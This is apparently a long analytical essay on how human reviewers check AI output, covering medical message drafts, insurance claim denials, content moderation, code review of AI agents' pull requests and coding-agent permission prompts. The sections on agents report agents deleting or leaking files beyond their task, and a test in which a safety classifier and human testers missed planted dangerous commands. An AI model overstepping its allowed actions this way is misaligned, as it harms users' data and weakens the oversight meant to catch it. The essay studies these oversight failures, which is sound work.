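More than 100 American health systems now use AI to draft replies to patients' messages, which doctors then edit or send unchanged. Biro and colleagues (2025) tested this approval step in a simulation where 20 primary care doctors handled 18 drafts, four of which contained a serious error. Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* lists the errors as a misspelt drug name, outdated advice about COVID-19 vaccination, a failure to recognise a possible blood clot, and a reply that treated a child's diabetic emergency as a stomach bug.

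In PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses to Patient Portal*, 20 doctors reviewed AI-drafted replies to patients, including four with errors. On average, they missed two thirds of the faulty drafts. At least 13 doctors missed each error, and only one corrected all four. Yet 90% said they trusted the drafts, and 75% thought them safe to use.

Between 35% and 45% of the doctors sent each faulty draft unedited. Since at least 65% missed each error, at least 20% must have edited the draft and left the error in. Those doctors were evidently looking for something when they read the draft, but the published figures don't show what. The unedited drafts are harder to interpret, because a doctor can read a draft closely, find it acceptable and send it unchanged.

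Most doctors missed both the misspelt drug name and the diabetic emergency. Spotting the emergency required them to read the child's symptoms and think of a diagnosis the AI hadn't mentioned, but the misspelling was visible in the draft. That complicates the prediction that reviewers keep the checks they can make on the screen. A fluent draft may lead doctors to focus on whether the reply sounds right as a whole, and a single wrong word does little to change that.

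Doctors may be more careful with real patients. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* found that, in pilots in working clinics, doctors used few of the drafts and needed to edit nearly all of those they did use. Editing uses up some of the time the drafts are supposed to save. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) reports that researchers analysed 146,000 conversations between patients and doctors at a rural health system and concluded that mistakes in AI drafts can slow doctors down. If a clinic gives doctors less time for messages because the AI writes the first draft, they may not have time to correct it.

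In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues (2025) gave 44 doctors in Pakistan 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. That is twelve and a half minutes per case, so lack of time is a poor explanation for the study's results. All the doctors had completed 20 hours of training in AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. They could consult suggestions from ChatGPT, and about 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. Half the doctors received the suggestions unaltered, and the other half received versions with deliberate errors in three of the six cases.

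Doctors with the unaltered suggestions scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 73.3% for those with the faulty ones. After adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points. That is an average over all six cases, so if the errors affected only the three cases that contained them, they lowered scores by about 28 points in each. Training, ample time and the freedom to ignore the AI were not enough to prevent this. The trial had no group without AI, so it can't show whether doctors would have done better alone.

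Doctors may also accept an AI's recommendation to avoid the consequences of disagreeing. *Clinician in the loop* (Toro-Tobon et al., 2026) gives the example of a thyroid lump that a specialist considers harmless and an AI flags as probable cancer. A specialist who overrides the AI has to document the decision and reassure the patient, and could be liable if the AI turns out to be right. Accepting the flag may lead to an unnecessary biopsy, but the specialist is less likely to have to defend it. Drug alerts usually don't create this pressure because doctors routinely override them. The paper concludes that regulators shouldn't count on clinicians as the final safeguard.

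### Cigna's denials in batches

Doctors at the American health insurer Cigna reportedly signed denials of payment without checking the claims themselves. The company's PxDx ("procedure-to-diagnosis") system compares the code for a test or treatment with the code for the patient's diagnosis. If the diagnosis isn't on the list of accepted reasons for that procedure, the system marks the claim for denial and a company doctor signs the denial. The news organisation ProPublica reported in 2023 that doctors signed these denials in batches without opening patients' files. Over two months in 2022, they denied more than 300,000 claims, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

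At that speed, 300,000 claims take 100 hours. At five minutes each, they would take 25,000 hours, the equivalent of about 78 doctors working full time for the two months. A doctor who signs 50 denials together may not look at any of them individually, so the average could overstate the attention each claim received.

If the report is accurate, this was rubber-stamping. The only check was the comparison of codes, which the software made. A doctor who opened the file might have found that a clinic had entered the wrong code, or that the patient needed the test for a good medical reason that wasn't on the list. Lavender's operators at least checked the target's sex themselves, though that check exposed little.

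Cigna called the reporting biased and incomplete. It said that PxDx is a simple sorting tool that matches codes without using AI, covers common, low-cost procedures, and speeds up payment to doctors. It also said that nobody is denied care, because the review happens after treatment. Reviewing claims after treatment does avoid denying care, but a patient whose claim fails may still have to pay the bill. And if a code mismatch were enough to settle whether a claim was payable, the doctor's signature would add nothing to the decision.

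The number of appeals is a poor measure of whether the denials were right. ProPublica reported that Cigna expected only about 5% of patients to appeal. If the other 95% paid without appealing, the system would look accurate, just as cursory reviews make the system at the benefits agency look accurate. An independent doctor could better estimate how many denials were right by fully reviewing a random sample of the denied claims.

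Patients sued Cigna in California in July 2023, alleging that it had rejected hundreds of thousands of claims without the individual examination that state law requires. Bloomberg Government's *Cigna Automated Claims Denial Lawsuit Gets Court's Go-Ahead* (2025) reports that in March 2025 Judge Dale Drozd let part of the case proceed but found that all six named plaintiffs had failed to support their claims for denied benefits, which he allowed them to amend. InsuranceNewsNet's *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit* reports that he also accepted Cigna's argument that three of them lacked standing to claim that PxDx had denied their treatment.

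A fourth plaintiff left the case under a *Joint Stipulation* (2026) of August 12, and two remained. Twelve days later, in a *Joint Stipulation and Proposed Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), both sides asked the judge to approve new deadlines. The plaintiffs would file their argument for representing a wider class of patients by October 29, 2026, and Cigna would respond by January 11, 2027. Cigna had by then produced nearly 2.1 million pages of documents, and its witnesses were also testifying for a similar case in Connecticut. An earlier order had set the California trial for November 30, 2027.

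## Content moderation: review scored on speed and agreement

Social media companies typically score moderators on how many posts they decide on and how often an auditor agrees with them. A moderator can do well on both scores without reading each post in context to judge whether it breaks the rules, which is the check that most needs a person.

### From flag to decision

Ofcom, the British communications regulator, describes the usual process. Software compares each upload with databases of known prohibited material and blocks any match. Other posts go online, typically within seconds. A classifier (software that estimates whether a post breaks a rule) may then flag a post, or a user may report it. A moderator who receives the post opens it, chooses the rule it breaks, if any, picks an action such as removal, and moves on to the next.

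The AI's recommendation is a classifier's flag on a post. If the post is flagged for a slur, the writer might be attacking someone, joking with a friend, or quoting abuse they received. The moderator can see the slur at once but may have to read the whole conversation to tell which.

*Judgement call* (2025), from the University of Queensland, reports that moderators in India routinely received about 1,500 items per eight-hour shift, which left them 15 to 20 seconds for each. Former YouTube moderators, some of whom sued the company, described an earlier quota of 100 to 300 videos a day, according to Gizmodo. Over eight hours, that allows between a minute and a half and five minutes for each. The Indian moderators also handled text, images and audio, so the two figures don't show that the work has sped up. Neither figure shows what moderators looked at before deciding.

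### Scored against an auditor's label

An auditor relabels a sample of the posts a moderator has reviewed, and the company scores quality by how often the two agree. Connext Global, an outsourcing firm, also recommends "golden sets" of benchmark posts and weekly sessions to keep reviewers consistent. A golden set contains planted errors only if it includes posts that the AI flagged wrongly. *Hard labour conditions of online moderators* (Chatterjee, Gupta and Thomas, 2025) reports that the Indian moderators had to be at least 95% accurate.

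Suppose a classifier flags 100 posts for containing a slur. Ninety-six break the rules, and in the other four a victim is quoting abuse. A moderator who removes all 100 without reading the conversations will agree with a careful auditor on 96, which meets the 95% agreement target but catches none of the classifier's four mistakes. A colleague who reads every conversation will score 100%, but at a minute per post can decide only 480 posts in a shift instead of 1,500.

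The incentive is worse if the auditor doesn't see the conversations either. The auditor will then label all 100 posts as violations, so the first moderator will score 100% and the careful one 96%. With two more such posts in the sample, the careful moderator would miss the target.

In general, a moderator gets the best score by choosing the label *L* that maximises

P(auditor chooses *L* | what the moderator has seen).

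This expression doesn't include the correct label. Reading further always takes time, and it improves the score only if it helps the reviewer predict the auditor's decision. Economists would expect the same in any job where managers measure only some of the duties.

In *Accounting for Trust and Safety*, Agarwal, Sohi and Cornelison (2026), who work at Meta, identify a related weakness in platform-wide audits. They point out that auditors share a rulebook, training and tools with the system they measure, so an audit can miss a mistake that both the auditors and the system make.

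Scoring agreement still helps ensure that two people who post the same thing get the same decision. It could encourage careful reading if auditors saw the full conversation and deliberately sampled posts where context matters. The argument that scoring agreement encourages guessing is based on moderators' incentives, and no experiment described here has tested it on them.

### What moderators in India still checked

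Chatterjee and colleagues watched some moderators work by having them share their screens. A supervisor had told one moderator to "ensure that none of the highlighted yellow words remained on the profile", and she removed the words without considering their context. The only check left was whether any yellow remained. That check is quick, requires only what is on the screen, and gives a result that a supervisor can see at a glance. The software that queues posts also often separates them from the surrounding conversation, so moderators may be unable to check the context even if they want to.

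The number of clicks affected decisions too. Another moderator needed four steps to reduce a post's visibility but only two to remove it or end a live stream. To keep pace, she skipped items flagged for reduced visibility, and impersonations stayed up until someone else handled them. On some platforms, according to the University of Queensland, moderators were more likely to remove this kind of content. A shortage of time can therefore make moderation too lenient or too harsh, depending on which action is quicker.

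The full study, *To let content be or not be* (2025), draws on interviews with 16 moderators and concludes that plausibility drove their decisions more than consistency did. The sample is too small to show how common these habits are, but the interviews are the most direct public evidence of which check remains in commercial moderation. People who know a researcher is watching are also more likely to take extra care than to cut corners.

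### How flags changed patrolling on Wikipedia

Wikipedia provides a natural experiment on whether an AI flag can replace a worse shortcut. Volunteers called patrollers check recent edits and revert (undo) damaging ones. They have no quota, but they see far more edits than they can examine. One quick shortcut is to look at whether the editor has an account, because unregistered editors cause more damage on average.

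*Effects of Algorithmic Flagging on Fairness* (TeBlunthuis, Hill and Halfaker, 2020) studied a tool that flagged suspicious edits on 23 language editions of Wikipedia between January 2019 and March 2020. A machine-learning system scored each edit from 0 to 1 for how likely it was to be damaging. The tool added a coloured flag when the score crossed the threshold for "maybe", "likely" or "very likely" damaging.

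An edit just below a threshold is almost the same quality as one just above it, so a sudden jump in reverts at the threshold is probably due to the flag. The researchers compared edits with scores within 0.03 of each threshold, using the model

ln[*P*/(1 − *P*)] = α₁*x* + τ*F* + α₂*xF* + α_w.

*P* is the probability that someone reverts the edit within 48 hours, and *x* is the distance of the edit's score from the threshold. *F* is 1 for a flagged edit and 0 otherwise, and α_w allows for differences between language editions. The terms in *x* account for the gradual rise in reverts as scores rise, so τ is the effect of the flag.

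The table gives the estimated chance of a revert on either side of the two lower thresholds.

| Threshold and editor | Just below, no flag | Just above, flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Maybe damaging, unregistered | 13.5% | 19.2% |
| Maybe damaging, registered | 4.6% | 14.3% |
| Likely damaging, unregistered | 33.5% | 50.2% |
| Likely damaging, registered | 15.5% | 44.5% |

Without a flag, patrollers were two to three times as likely to revert an unregistered editor's work as a registered editor's work with a similar score. Flags narrowed the gap from 8.9 percentage points to 4.9 at the lower threshold, and from 18 to 5.7 at the higher one, mainly because patrollers began to revert bad edits by registered editors that they had been missing. The scoring system was biased against unregistered editors, but TeBlunthuis and colleagues explain that this bias would have had the opposite effect on the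 results.

More reverts don't prove better judgment, since patrollers might have just obeyed the flag. The researchers therefore measured the share of reverts that a third person undid, since undoing a revert suggests it was a mistake. For unregistered editors' work, this share fell from 3.08% to 2.81% at the "likely damaging" threshold. That is weak evidence that patrollers weren't following the flag blindly, though the third person may have seen the flag too.

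Some easy cues still mattered when edits were flagged. Just below the lowest flagging threshold, edits by registered editors without a profile page had a 5.6% chance of being reverted, compared with 4.0% for those with one. Just above it, the chances were 18.1% and 7.4%, so the flag widened the gap. At the "very likely damaging" threshold, flags had a slightly larger effect on unregistered editors than on registered ones, although bots on some editions also automatically revert edits at that threshold.

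In other reviews, organisations should compare an AI flag with what reviewers would use without it. A flag that responds to the content of an edit can be a better guide than the editor's registration status, even if reviewers rely on the flag too much. But the agency's reviewers would gain little from another flag on files whose names don't match.

### When AI decides and people handle the rest

On the largest platforms, AI now makes many decisions without any reviewer. *TikTok is cutting human moderators in favour of AI* (Elton, 2026) describes the company as moving to "AI-first" moderation. TikTok had 3,738 moderators covering the EU in the first half of 2026, about 41% fewer than in October 2024. It removed about 104 million uploads in those six months, 94.1% of them without human review, according to *TikTok reports 189 million monthly users in the EU* (Drecksler, 2026). TikTok said 97.6%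 of its automated decisions in the previous half-year were correct, Social Media Today reports. At that rate, about 2.3 million of the unreviewed removals in the first half of 2026 would have been wrong.

The other 5.9% comes to about 6.1 million removals, or roughly 13 per moderator per working day. Moderators also review posts they leave up, so their actual workload is far higher, and these counts can't show how long they spend on each post.

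AI was doing half of Meta's content review by June 2026, according to Hutchinson's *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI* (2026). Meta reportedly wants to raise that share to more than 90% by the end of the year, but only for specific content formats, according to The News International's *Why Meta plans to replace 90% of content moderation with AI* (2026). People usually handle appeals, according to 凤凰网科技's *Meta被曝使用AI取代人工审核员 大模型已接管50%请求* (2026), a Chinese summary of the Financial Times report behind these stories.

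Dupré (2026) reports in *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* that by November, Meta employees were describing "skeleton teams" and AI that missed nuance, especially in languages other than English. Meta replied that its newer systems made 13% fewer mistakes than people and found 10% more violations in its latest tests. Both accounts could be true, because average performance can improve while decisions in less common languages get worse. If the people in Meta's comparison had 20 seconds per post, the results don't show that AI would outperform a person with time to read the conversation.

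Handing the easy posts to AI also raises the average time a moderator needs per post. Suppose 90% of posts take ten seconds to judge properly and 10% take two minutes. The average is 21 seconds, so a moderator could decide nearly 1,400 posts in an eight-hour shift. If AI takes all the easy posts, the average rises to two minutes and the same moderator can decide only 240. A platform that kept the old quota would force moderators to skip checks on the posts it had kept for human judgment. Public figures on staffing and automation don't show whether platforms have lowered their quotas.

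Outsiders also can't reliably tell from the EU's transparency database, where platforms must explain each moderation decision, whether a person made a decision, let alone which checks the person made. Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026) examined 630 million entries from the second half of 2025 in *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*. X labelled nearly all its decisions as not automated, although it made them almost as soon as the content appeared. Facebook and Instagram described extensive automation in their own reports but labelled no database entry as fully automated.

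Platforms' accuracy figures can also hide missed violations. Facebook reported that its automated moderation was 100% accurate, after rounding. It also reported that 96% of the content the system acted on broke the rules (precision) and that the system found only 52% of violations (recall). Accuracy can still be close to 100% because almost all posts are harmless, just as the agency's approval rate looks good when reviewers miss nearly every error.

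### What reversals on appeal reveal

Successful appeals are the largest public record of moderation mistakes. In the first two years of the Digital Services Act, the EU law on online platforms, users appealed 165 million decisions through the platforms' own systems, and the platforms reversed almost 50 million of them (30%), according to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026).

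The 30% is the share of appealed decisions that were reversed, not the share of all decisions that were wrong. Suppose a platform removes 100,000 posts, users appeal 10,000 of the removals, and the platform reverses 3,000. The error rate is 3% if every other removal was right, but it could be far higher if many people with good cases never appealed. People who feel wronged are more likely to appeal, which tends to push the reversal rate above the overall error rate.

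Agarwal and colleagues show that reversals are still useful as a minimum. Let *D* be the number of removals, *F* the number that were wrong under the platform's own policy, and *R* the number it later reversed. Some reversals may be goodwill gestures or responses to new evidence, so let ε be the share that don't admit a mistake. Then

*F*/*D* ≥ (1 − ε)*R*/*D*.

In their example, a platform that allows itself a 3% error rate removes a million posts and reverses 47,000 of those decisions. If every reversal corrected a wrongful removal, at least 4.7% of the removals were wrong. The platform missed its target unless more than 36.2% of the reversals were themselves mistaken. If few users appeal, this minimum is less informative but still valid, provided that every reversal belongs to one of the million removals. However, a low reversal count can't show that moderation is good.

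Reversal rates also depend on who hears the appeal and who brings it. Tumblr granted 42% of user appeals in the second half of 2025, according to its owner, Automattic. Users can also take disputes to Appeals Centre Europe, an independent body whose rulings don't bind the platforms. When its staff could review the content, they overturned 52% of removals and 63% of decisions to leave a post up, according to its *Transparency Report* (2026). User Rights, another such body, found 84.4% of platform decisions unjustified, according to DSA Observatory's *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement*. Campaign groups bring many of the hate speech complaints and probably choose strong cases.

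Appeals Centre Europe also made 7,378 rulings in users' favour without examining the posts, only because the platform hadn't supplied them. Counting these as moderation mistakes would raise the centre's overall overturn rate from 59% to 88%.

The centre's chief executive, Thomas Hughes, links many failures to weak review of context and limited language expertise, according to Courthouse News' *Big Tech's moderation mistakes are piling up in Europe's appeals system*. In one case, Facebook removed a Czech photographer's nude picture even though the photographer had blurred the nipples, as Meta's rules required. The check seems to have covered nudity but not the exception. It is unclear from the public account whether a hurried moderator or a classifier acting alone made the decision.

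Appeals are a limited measure of human review because some removals are fully automated. Reversing one of these removals shows that the AI made an error, but not that a reviewer missed it. To estimate how many errors reviewers miss, a platform would have to count reversals of human-approved decisions separately. It would also have to monitor how strictly it judges appeals, because granting fewer appeals would lower the count even if reviewers missed just as many errors.

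## Software: pull requests and permission prompts

Software developers review AI recommendations at two approval steps. When a coding agent (an AI system that writes and runs code largely by itself) finishes a change, it opens a pull request, a proposal that a colleague must accept before the change joins the shared code. While the agent is still working, it may also ask its user for permission to run a command. Both steps leave digital records, so researchers can count approvals and comments in large numbers. The records cover what reviewers typed and clicked, but seldom what they read.

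### What a pull request review is for

A reviewer should judge whether the code does what it is meant to do, opens a security hole, or fits the design of the rest of the system, and whether the tests would reveal a fault. (Tests are small programs that run the code and compare the result with the expected one.) Review also spreads knowledge of the code, so that someone other than the author can repair it later. Both purposes require reading the change alongside the code around it.

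A reviewer can see at once that the tests passed, the code is neatly laid out, and a tidy description explains the change. Suppose an agent adds a page where customers download an invoice by typing its number. The tests pass because they request an invoice and receive it. But the code never checks that the invoice belongs to the customer asking for it, so anyone can read other people's invoices by changing the number. The test results and the description don't reveal this fault, so to find it a reviewer has to ask who is allowed to download each invoice.

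These signs were probably more useful when people wrote the code, because careless people often write careless-looking code, while an AI can write a wrong change as neatly as a right one. Agents also typically run the tests and revise their work until it passes, so the reviewer learns little from a pass, just as reviewers at the benefits agency learned little from matching names once the AI compared them itself. If the agent wrote the tests too, they may miss the same cases as the code. Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Who Pays the Review Cost?*, point out that a pull request can have a polished description and generated tests and still leave reviewers unsure about unusual cases, maintainability and who will look after the code.

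### How often people review agents' code

Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026), in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, examined 33,596 pull requests that AI agents had opened in popular projects on GitHub, a website where developers share code. Of these, 61.4% had no recorded review. Only AI systems had reviewed another 22.7%, and a person had visibly taken part in the remaining 15.9%.

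In these figures, a change that someone reads closely and approves without commenting counts as unreviewed, so people looked at more than 15.9% of the changes, though how many more is unknown. Visible participation also doesn't necessarily mean careful review, since it includes comments such as "lgtm" ("looks good to me") and instructions telling an agent to fix something.

In projects that had pull requests from both agents and people, a person visibly took part in 30.1% of the agents' and 30.8% of the people's. The low figure therefore seems to reflect a habit of light review in these projects rather than anything specific to AI. The kind of review did differ. Among reviewed pull requests, people were the only reviewers for 8% of the agents' and 25% of the people's. About 26% of human comments on agents' work were instructions to an AI, compared with under 2% on people's work. Someone who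 writes "fix the failing test" may not have judged the rest of the change.

Human review of agents' code may also have become more common. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) examined accepted pull requests. In mid-2025, over 50% of agents' changes had no human review. By early 2026, the share had fallen towards the rate for people's changes, which stayed at about 14%. However, in 40.1% of cases, the only person who examined an agent's change was the developer who had set the agent to work, compared with 21.5% for changes written by people. Whether agents' code gets more or less independent review than people's code depends on whether that developer counts as a reviewer or the author.

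Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) reached a gloomier conclusion in *Habituation at the Gate*, which followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed agents' code. The overall approval rate rose from 30.1% in the earlier half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the later half. Comments on particular lines of code fell by 22% between the first tenth of people's reviews and the last tenth. Approval of human-written changes in the same projects fell over roughly the same months, so reviewers weren't becoming more lenient about everything.

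Yu and colleagues think habituation is the most likely explanation, partly because the reviewers whose approval rates rose most also tended to cut their comments most. This is weak evidence, because a reviewer who finds fewer faults will approve more and comment less even while reading just as closely. All four of the main agents were updated during the study, so their code may have improved. The researchers had no measure of code quality, so they can't tell whether the reviewers became habituated or the agents got better.

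### What practitioners believe and what they report doing

Agarwal and Miller's team found that equally defensible methods could show such trends going in opposite directions, so they looked for explanations instead. They collected 38,709 articles and Reddit threads about code review, had a language model label a sample of 3,100, and then built a causal theory, largely by hand, with 26 factors and 67 links between them.

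Several factors affect how closely people read agents' code. Agents produce code faster than reviewers can read it, so reviewers skim. Polished code makes them less careful, and one practitioner wrote that reviewers "pattern-match against 'looks professional' and approve faster." No human author can explain why the agent wrote the code as it did, so a reviewer who wants to judge its purpose has to work it out. Skimming also leaves people knowing less about their own software, which makes the next review harder. Suspicion of AI, by contrast, makes people read more.

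If the theory is right, the one check reviewers still make may well be whether the work looks neat. But Agarwal and colleagues present the theory as a set of claims to test, and they haven't tested them. Their material is opinion, some of it from companies with products to sell and some of it perhaps written by AI.

Developers in a survey described themselves as more demanding than this. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) asked 239 practitioners in 31 countries the same questions about human-written and AI-written pull requests.

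| Usual practice, according to respondents | Human-written | AI-written |
|---|---|---|
| Approve once tests cover the risky behaviour | 41.0% | 23.8% |
| Approve once they have reasoned through the critical cases themselves | 28.5% | 55.2% |
| Block approval while part of the change remains uncertain | 19.4% | 43.9% |

In total, 61.1% said they required more evidence for AI-written changes. These reviewers say they rely less on the easy sign and more on the slow check, which is the opposite of checklist collapse. But their answers may reflect their intentions better than their daily practice. The survey relied on people's accounts of what they usually do, so it couldn't show what they do when 20 changes are waiting.

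Rahman and colleagues describe an experiment by Singh and colleagues in which 385 developers decided whether to accept a code revision. Labelling the revision as AI-written made no clear difference to their decisions, but they accepted more wrong revisions when the code was more complex. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) cites eye-tracking research in which developers looked longer at code labelled as AI-written but did not review it more thoroughly overall.

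### A company that doubled its output

The fullest record of what happens to review when AI speeds up the writing of code comes from one software company. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) analyses 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers there, from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a target of doubling the number of accepted pull requests per engineer within a year.

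| Measure | Before | By the end |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Share with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Share with a comment written by a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| Share that people approved without comment | About 50% | About 50% |
| Share with an AI review | 19% | 84% |

The company's total pull requests rose 3.1-fold and its reviewers only 1.5-fold, so the load per reviewer doubled. If each review needed as much time as before, the coverage ratio halved. It probably fell further, because the median pull request also grew from 35 changed lines to 61.

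The median reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month, but approved roughly twice as many without comment. The number of pull requests that no person reviewed rose about ninefold, if the shares in the table apply to the total volume. Reviewers therefore seem to have done the same amount of careful work and let the extra pull requests through, which looks more like selective review than one quick check on everything. But some silent approvals may have followed a careful reading, and the records don't show which criteria reviewers applied. Some of the change was also deliberate, because late in the study the company began sending pull requests through AI review and automatic approval.

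Other figures suggest that people don't simply approve AI code without reading it. At this company, AI-written pull requests drew about 9% more human comments than other pull requests by the same author, after adjusting for size and month, and took about 20% longer to get from first human review to acceptance. According to Rahman et al., *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* analysed 278,790 review conversations and found that people went through 11.8% more rounds of review on AI-generated code than on human-written code. He et al. found no difference in the number of rounds. Extra comments and rounds suggest that somebody is reading the code, but they could also mean that the code has more faults or that agents need repeated instructions.

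### What revert rates can miss

The share of pull requests that reverted earlier ones fell slightly across the company, and it did not rise when individual developers adopted AI. It might have risen if thinner review had let many more faults through. In the two weeks after an AI-written change, authors were also no more likely to follow it with a bug fix than with a new feature. He and colleagues read these results as evidence against a sudden drop in quality.

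That is a reasonable reading. Fewer human comments do not necessarily mean that more serious problems got through, because the AI reviewers may have caught what people no longer looked for, or the missing comments may have been mostly about style.

But developers revert a fault only after someone notices it. The revert rate is therefore the share of changes that are faulty multiplied by the share of those that someone later notices and reverts. Suppose 4% of changes are faulty and developers revert half of those, for a revert rate of 2%. If the faulty share rises to 6% while people who know the code less well revert only a third of the faults, the rate is still 2%. The invoice page in the earlier example would stay in place until someone tried another customer's number. Duplicated or confusing code may never lead to a revert, because it only slows later work.

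Developers also often fix a fault with a new change instead of reverting the old one. He and colleagues estimate that bug fixes per developer rose 2.6-fold, compared with 1.8-fold for all pull requests. They can't tell whether the extra fixes dealt with old faults or with new ones that AI had introduced. Reverts per developer rose an estimated 1.4-fold, so developers had more failures to deal with even though each change was less likely to cause one. The researchers warn that counts of reverts and follow-up fixes miss defects, outages and maintenance costs.

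### What a permission prompt lets the user see

A permission prompt usually gives the user less information to judge by than a pull request gives a reviewer. The user needs to work out whether the command fits the task, what it will change, and whether they could undo the damage. The prompt shows the command, but it may be impossible to tell from the text what the command will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of `python3 setup.py`, which looks routine but runs whatever code the file contains. Even a rested user with plenty of time could wrongly approve it unless they opened the file.

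Zhong and colleagues collected 290 public reports of agents misusing files, for example by deleting, overwriting or leaking them. Weaknesses in the user's review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of these, the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the permission prompt told the user too little (some reports involved both). One user turned off deletion protection so an agent could remove duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project. People tend to report disasters, so these counts don't measure how often approvals go wrong.

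Salerno and colleagues asked 107 software practitioners how they handle the prompts. Respondents could choose more than one answer.

| Reported habit | Share |
|---|---|
| Read the prompt carefully | 47.7% |
| Skim it | 33.6% |
| Check which file it names | 31.8% |
| Focus on the command or title | 25.2% |
| Approve by default | 20.6% |

The middle three answers are some of the most direct evidence of which checks people still make at this step. Respondents also described sensible shortcuts. Nearly all (98.1%) were more willing to let an agent read files than take other actions, and 81.3% were more willing to approve an action with clear limits on what it could reach. These shortcuts would still miss a good deal of harm. Of the incidents and demonstrated attacks that Zhong and colleagues studied, 17% were leaks of secrets, which an agent can begin just by reading a file. More than half of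 the harm occurred inside the project folder, where a user who checks only the location would expect the agent to be working.

A third of Salerno and colleagues' respondents admitted becoming less careful over time, and the true share may be higher. One interviewee complained that having to click every ten seconds defeated the point of being faster. The researchers also describe an experiment by Yan in which 113 people supervised a simulated day of an agent's work. Most of the actions that overstepped the agent's task went ahead because a person explicitly approved them.

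### Anthropic's test with a planted command

In Anthropic's experiment on Claude Code, published in August 2026, 143 of the 1,053 paid testers (13.6%) refused the planted dangerous command. Anthropic had hired them through a research vendor for a coding study, and they knew they were being evaluated but not on what. They worked in an environment built for the study, where approving the command did no harm.

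Anthropic also ran the same commands through the classifier that replaces permission prompts in its auto mode, and the classifier stopped 89% of them. Anthropic reports how often the testers and the classifier disagreed, and the other figures in the table are calculated by subtraction.

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
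| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Testers refused 15% of the commands that the classifier blocked but only 5% of those it missed, where a second reviewer would have been most useful. Adding the testers' refusals to the classifier's would have raised the catch rate from 89.0% to 89.6%.

The classifier's catch rate stayed level regardless of session length, while the testers' fell from about 17% to about 5% after 50 prompts. The fall may reflect fatigue or differences between testers, since each tester saw only one planted command. Those who had already answered 50 prompts may have clicked fastest from the start. Planting several commands in each session would have separated the two explanations, although testers might have become suspicious after the first.

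The artificial setting could have raised or lowered the catch rate. Testers with no project of their own to lose had less reason to read the prompts. But the planted command was unrelated to the agent's task, so it may have been easier to spot than a real mistake, which usually resembles a step in the task.

The experiment also compared the two catch rates only on dangerous commands, so a classifier that blocked everything would have scored 100%. An earlier engineering post by Anthropic describes a classifier that wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by the company's employees. It missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what its user wanted, though with so few cases the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. Software can also accept an easy sign in place of the full check. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified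 the danger but treated something the user had said as permission. For example, a request to "clean up" a pull request doesn't authorise overwriting its history.

Anthropic was defending its decision to make auto mode the default for many users, so independent researchers should repeat the test with developers working on their own code. But the gap is too large for modest flaws in the test to explain. Even if people caught three times as many dangerous commands in real projects, they would miss about 59%.

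Anthropic's evidence from ordinary use is weaker, because users chose their own mode and may have kept manual approval for riskier work. Among sessions that its safety systems had flagged in May and June 2026, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. The company still recommends that people review the agent's actions for high-stakes changes to production systems.

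### Why users reject plans but approve commands

Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, up from the 93% in Anthropic's earlier post. But they reject 39% of the plans the program presents for the work ahead, so people who use coding agents are evidently willing to refuse.

Plans are easier to judge than individual commands, and there are far fewer of them. A plan describes in ordinary language what the agent intends to do, so users can compare it with what they wanted. They also see the plan before the agent starts work, when changing course is easy, whereas refusing a command interrupts a job halfway through.

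The contrast is weaker evidence of careful review than it looks, because 39% is the share of plans that users rejected, not the share of dangerous plans that they caught. A user may reject a safe plan because they prefer another approach. If 40% of plans needed changes and 1% of commands were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would also reject far more plans than commands. Nobody has reported how many users would notice a dangerous step in the middle of a sensible plan.

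Many users have also stopped seeing some of the prompts. Anthropic reports that by June 2026, almost half of those who used Claude Code from the command line had written a rule that let certain commands run without asking. About 62% of users had either clicked "don't ask again" for such commands or used the mode that skips prompts, and a quarter of interactive sessions began in that mode. The 97% therefore covers only the prompts that remained. A team that audited those approvals would have no record of the commands that ran without a prompt.

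## Testing whether a review has shrunk to one check

Most organisations already keep approval rates, override rates and completed checklists, but all three can look good even when a review has shrunk to one check. An auditor can use five better tests to find out which checks reviewers make. The quickest takes an afternoon with the system's logs, and the most informative is to repeat the full review on a random sample of files.

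### Why the usual records are weak evidence

The override rate is the share of recommendations that reviewers don't approve, so it has the same weakness as the approval rate. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a paper from the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), cites an audit of VioGén, a Spanish system that assesses the risk of domestic violence. Police officers followed its recommendations in 95% of cases. We can't tell whether that was too often without knowing the system's error rate.

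A log of overrides is more useful if it includes the reasons, as *Human review* recommends in its guidance for the ICO, Britain's data protection regulator. If a reviewer at the benefits agency makes only check (a), all of their overrides will concern a name or address. The AI makes about 12 type (d) errors a day, so reviewers who read the cited documents would reject about 60 files a week for those errors. A week with no such rejections is strong evidence that nobody is making check (d).

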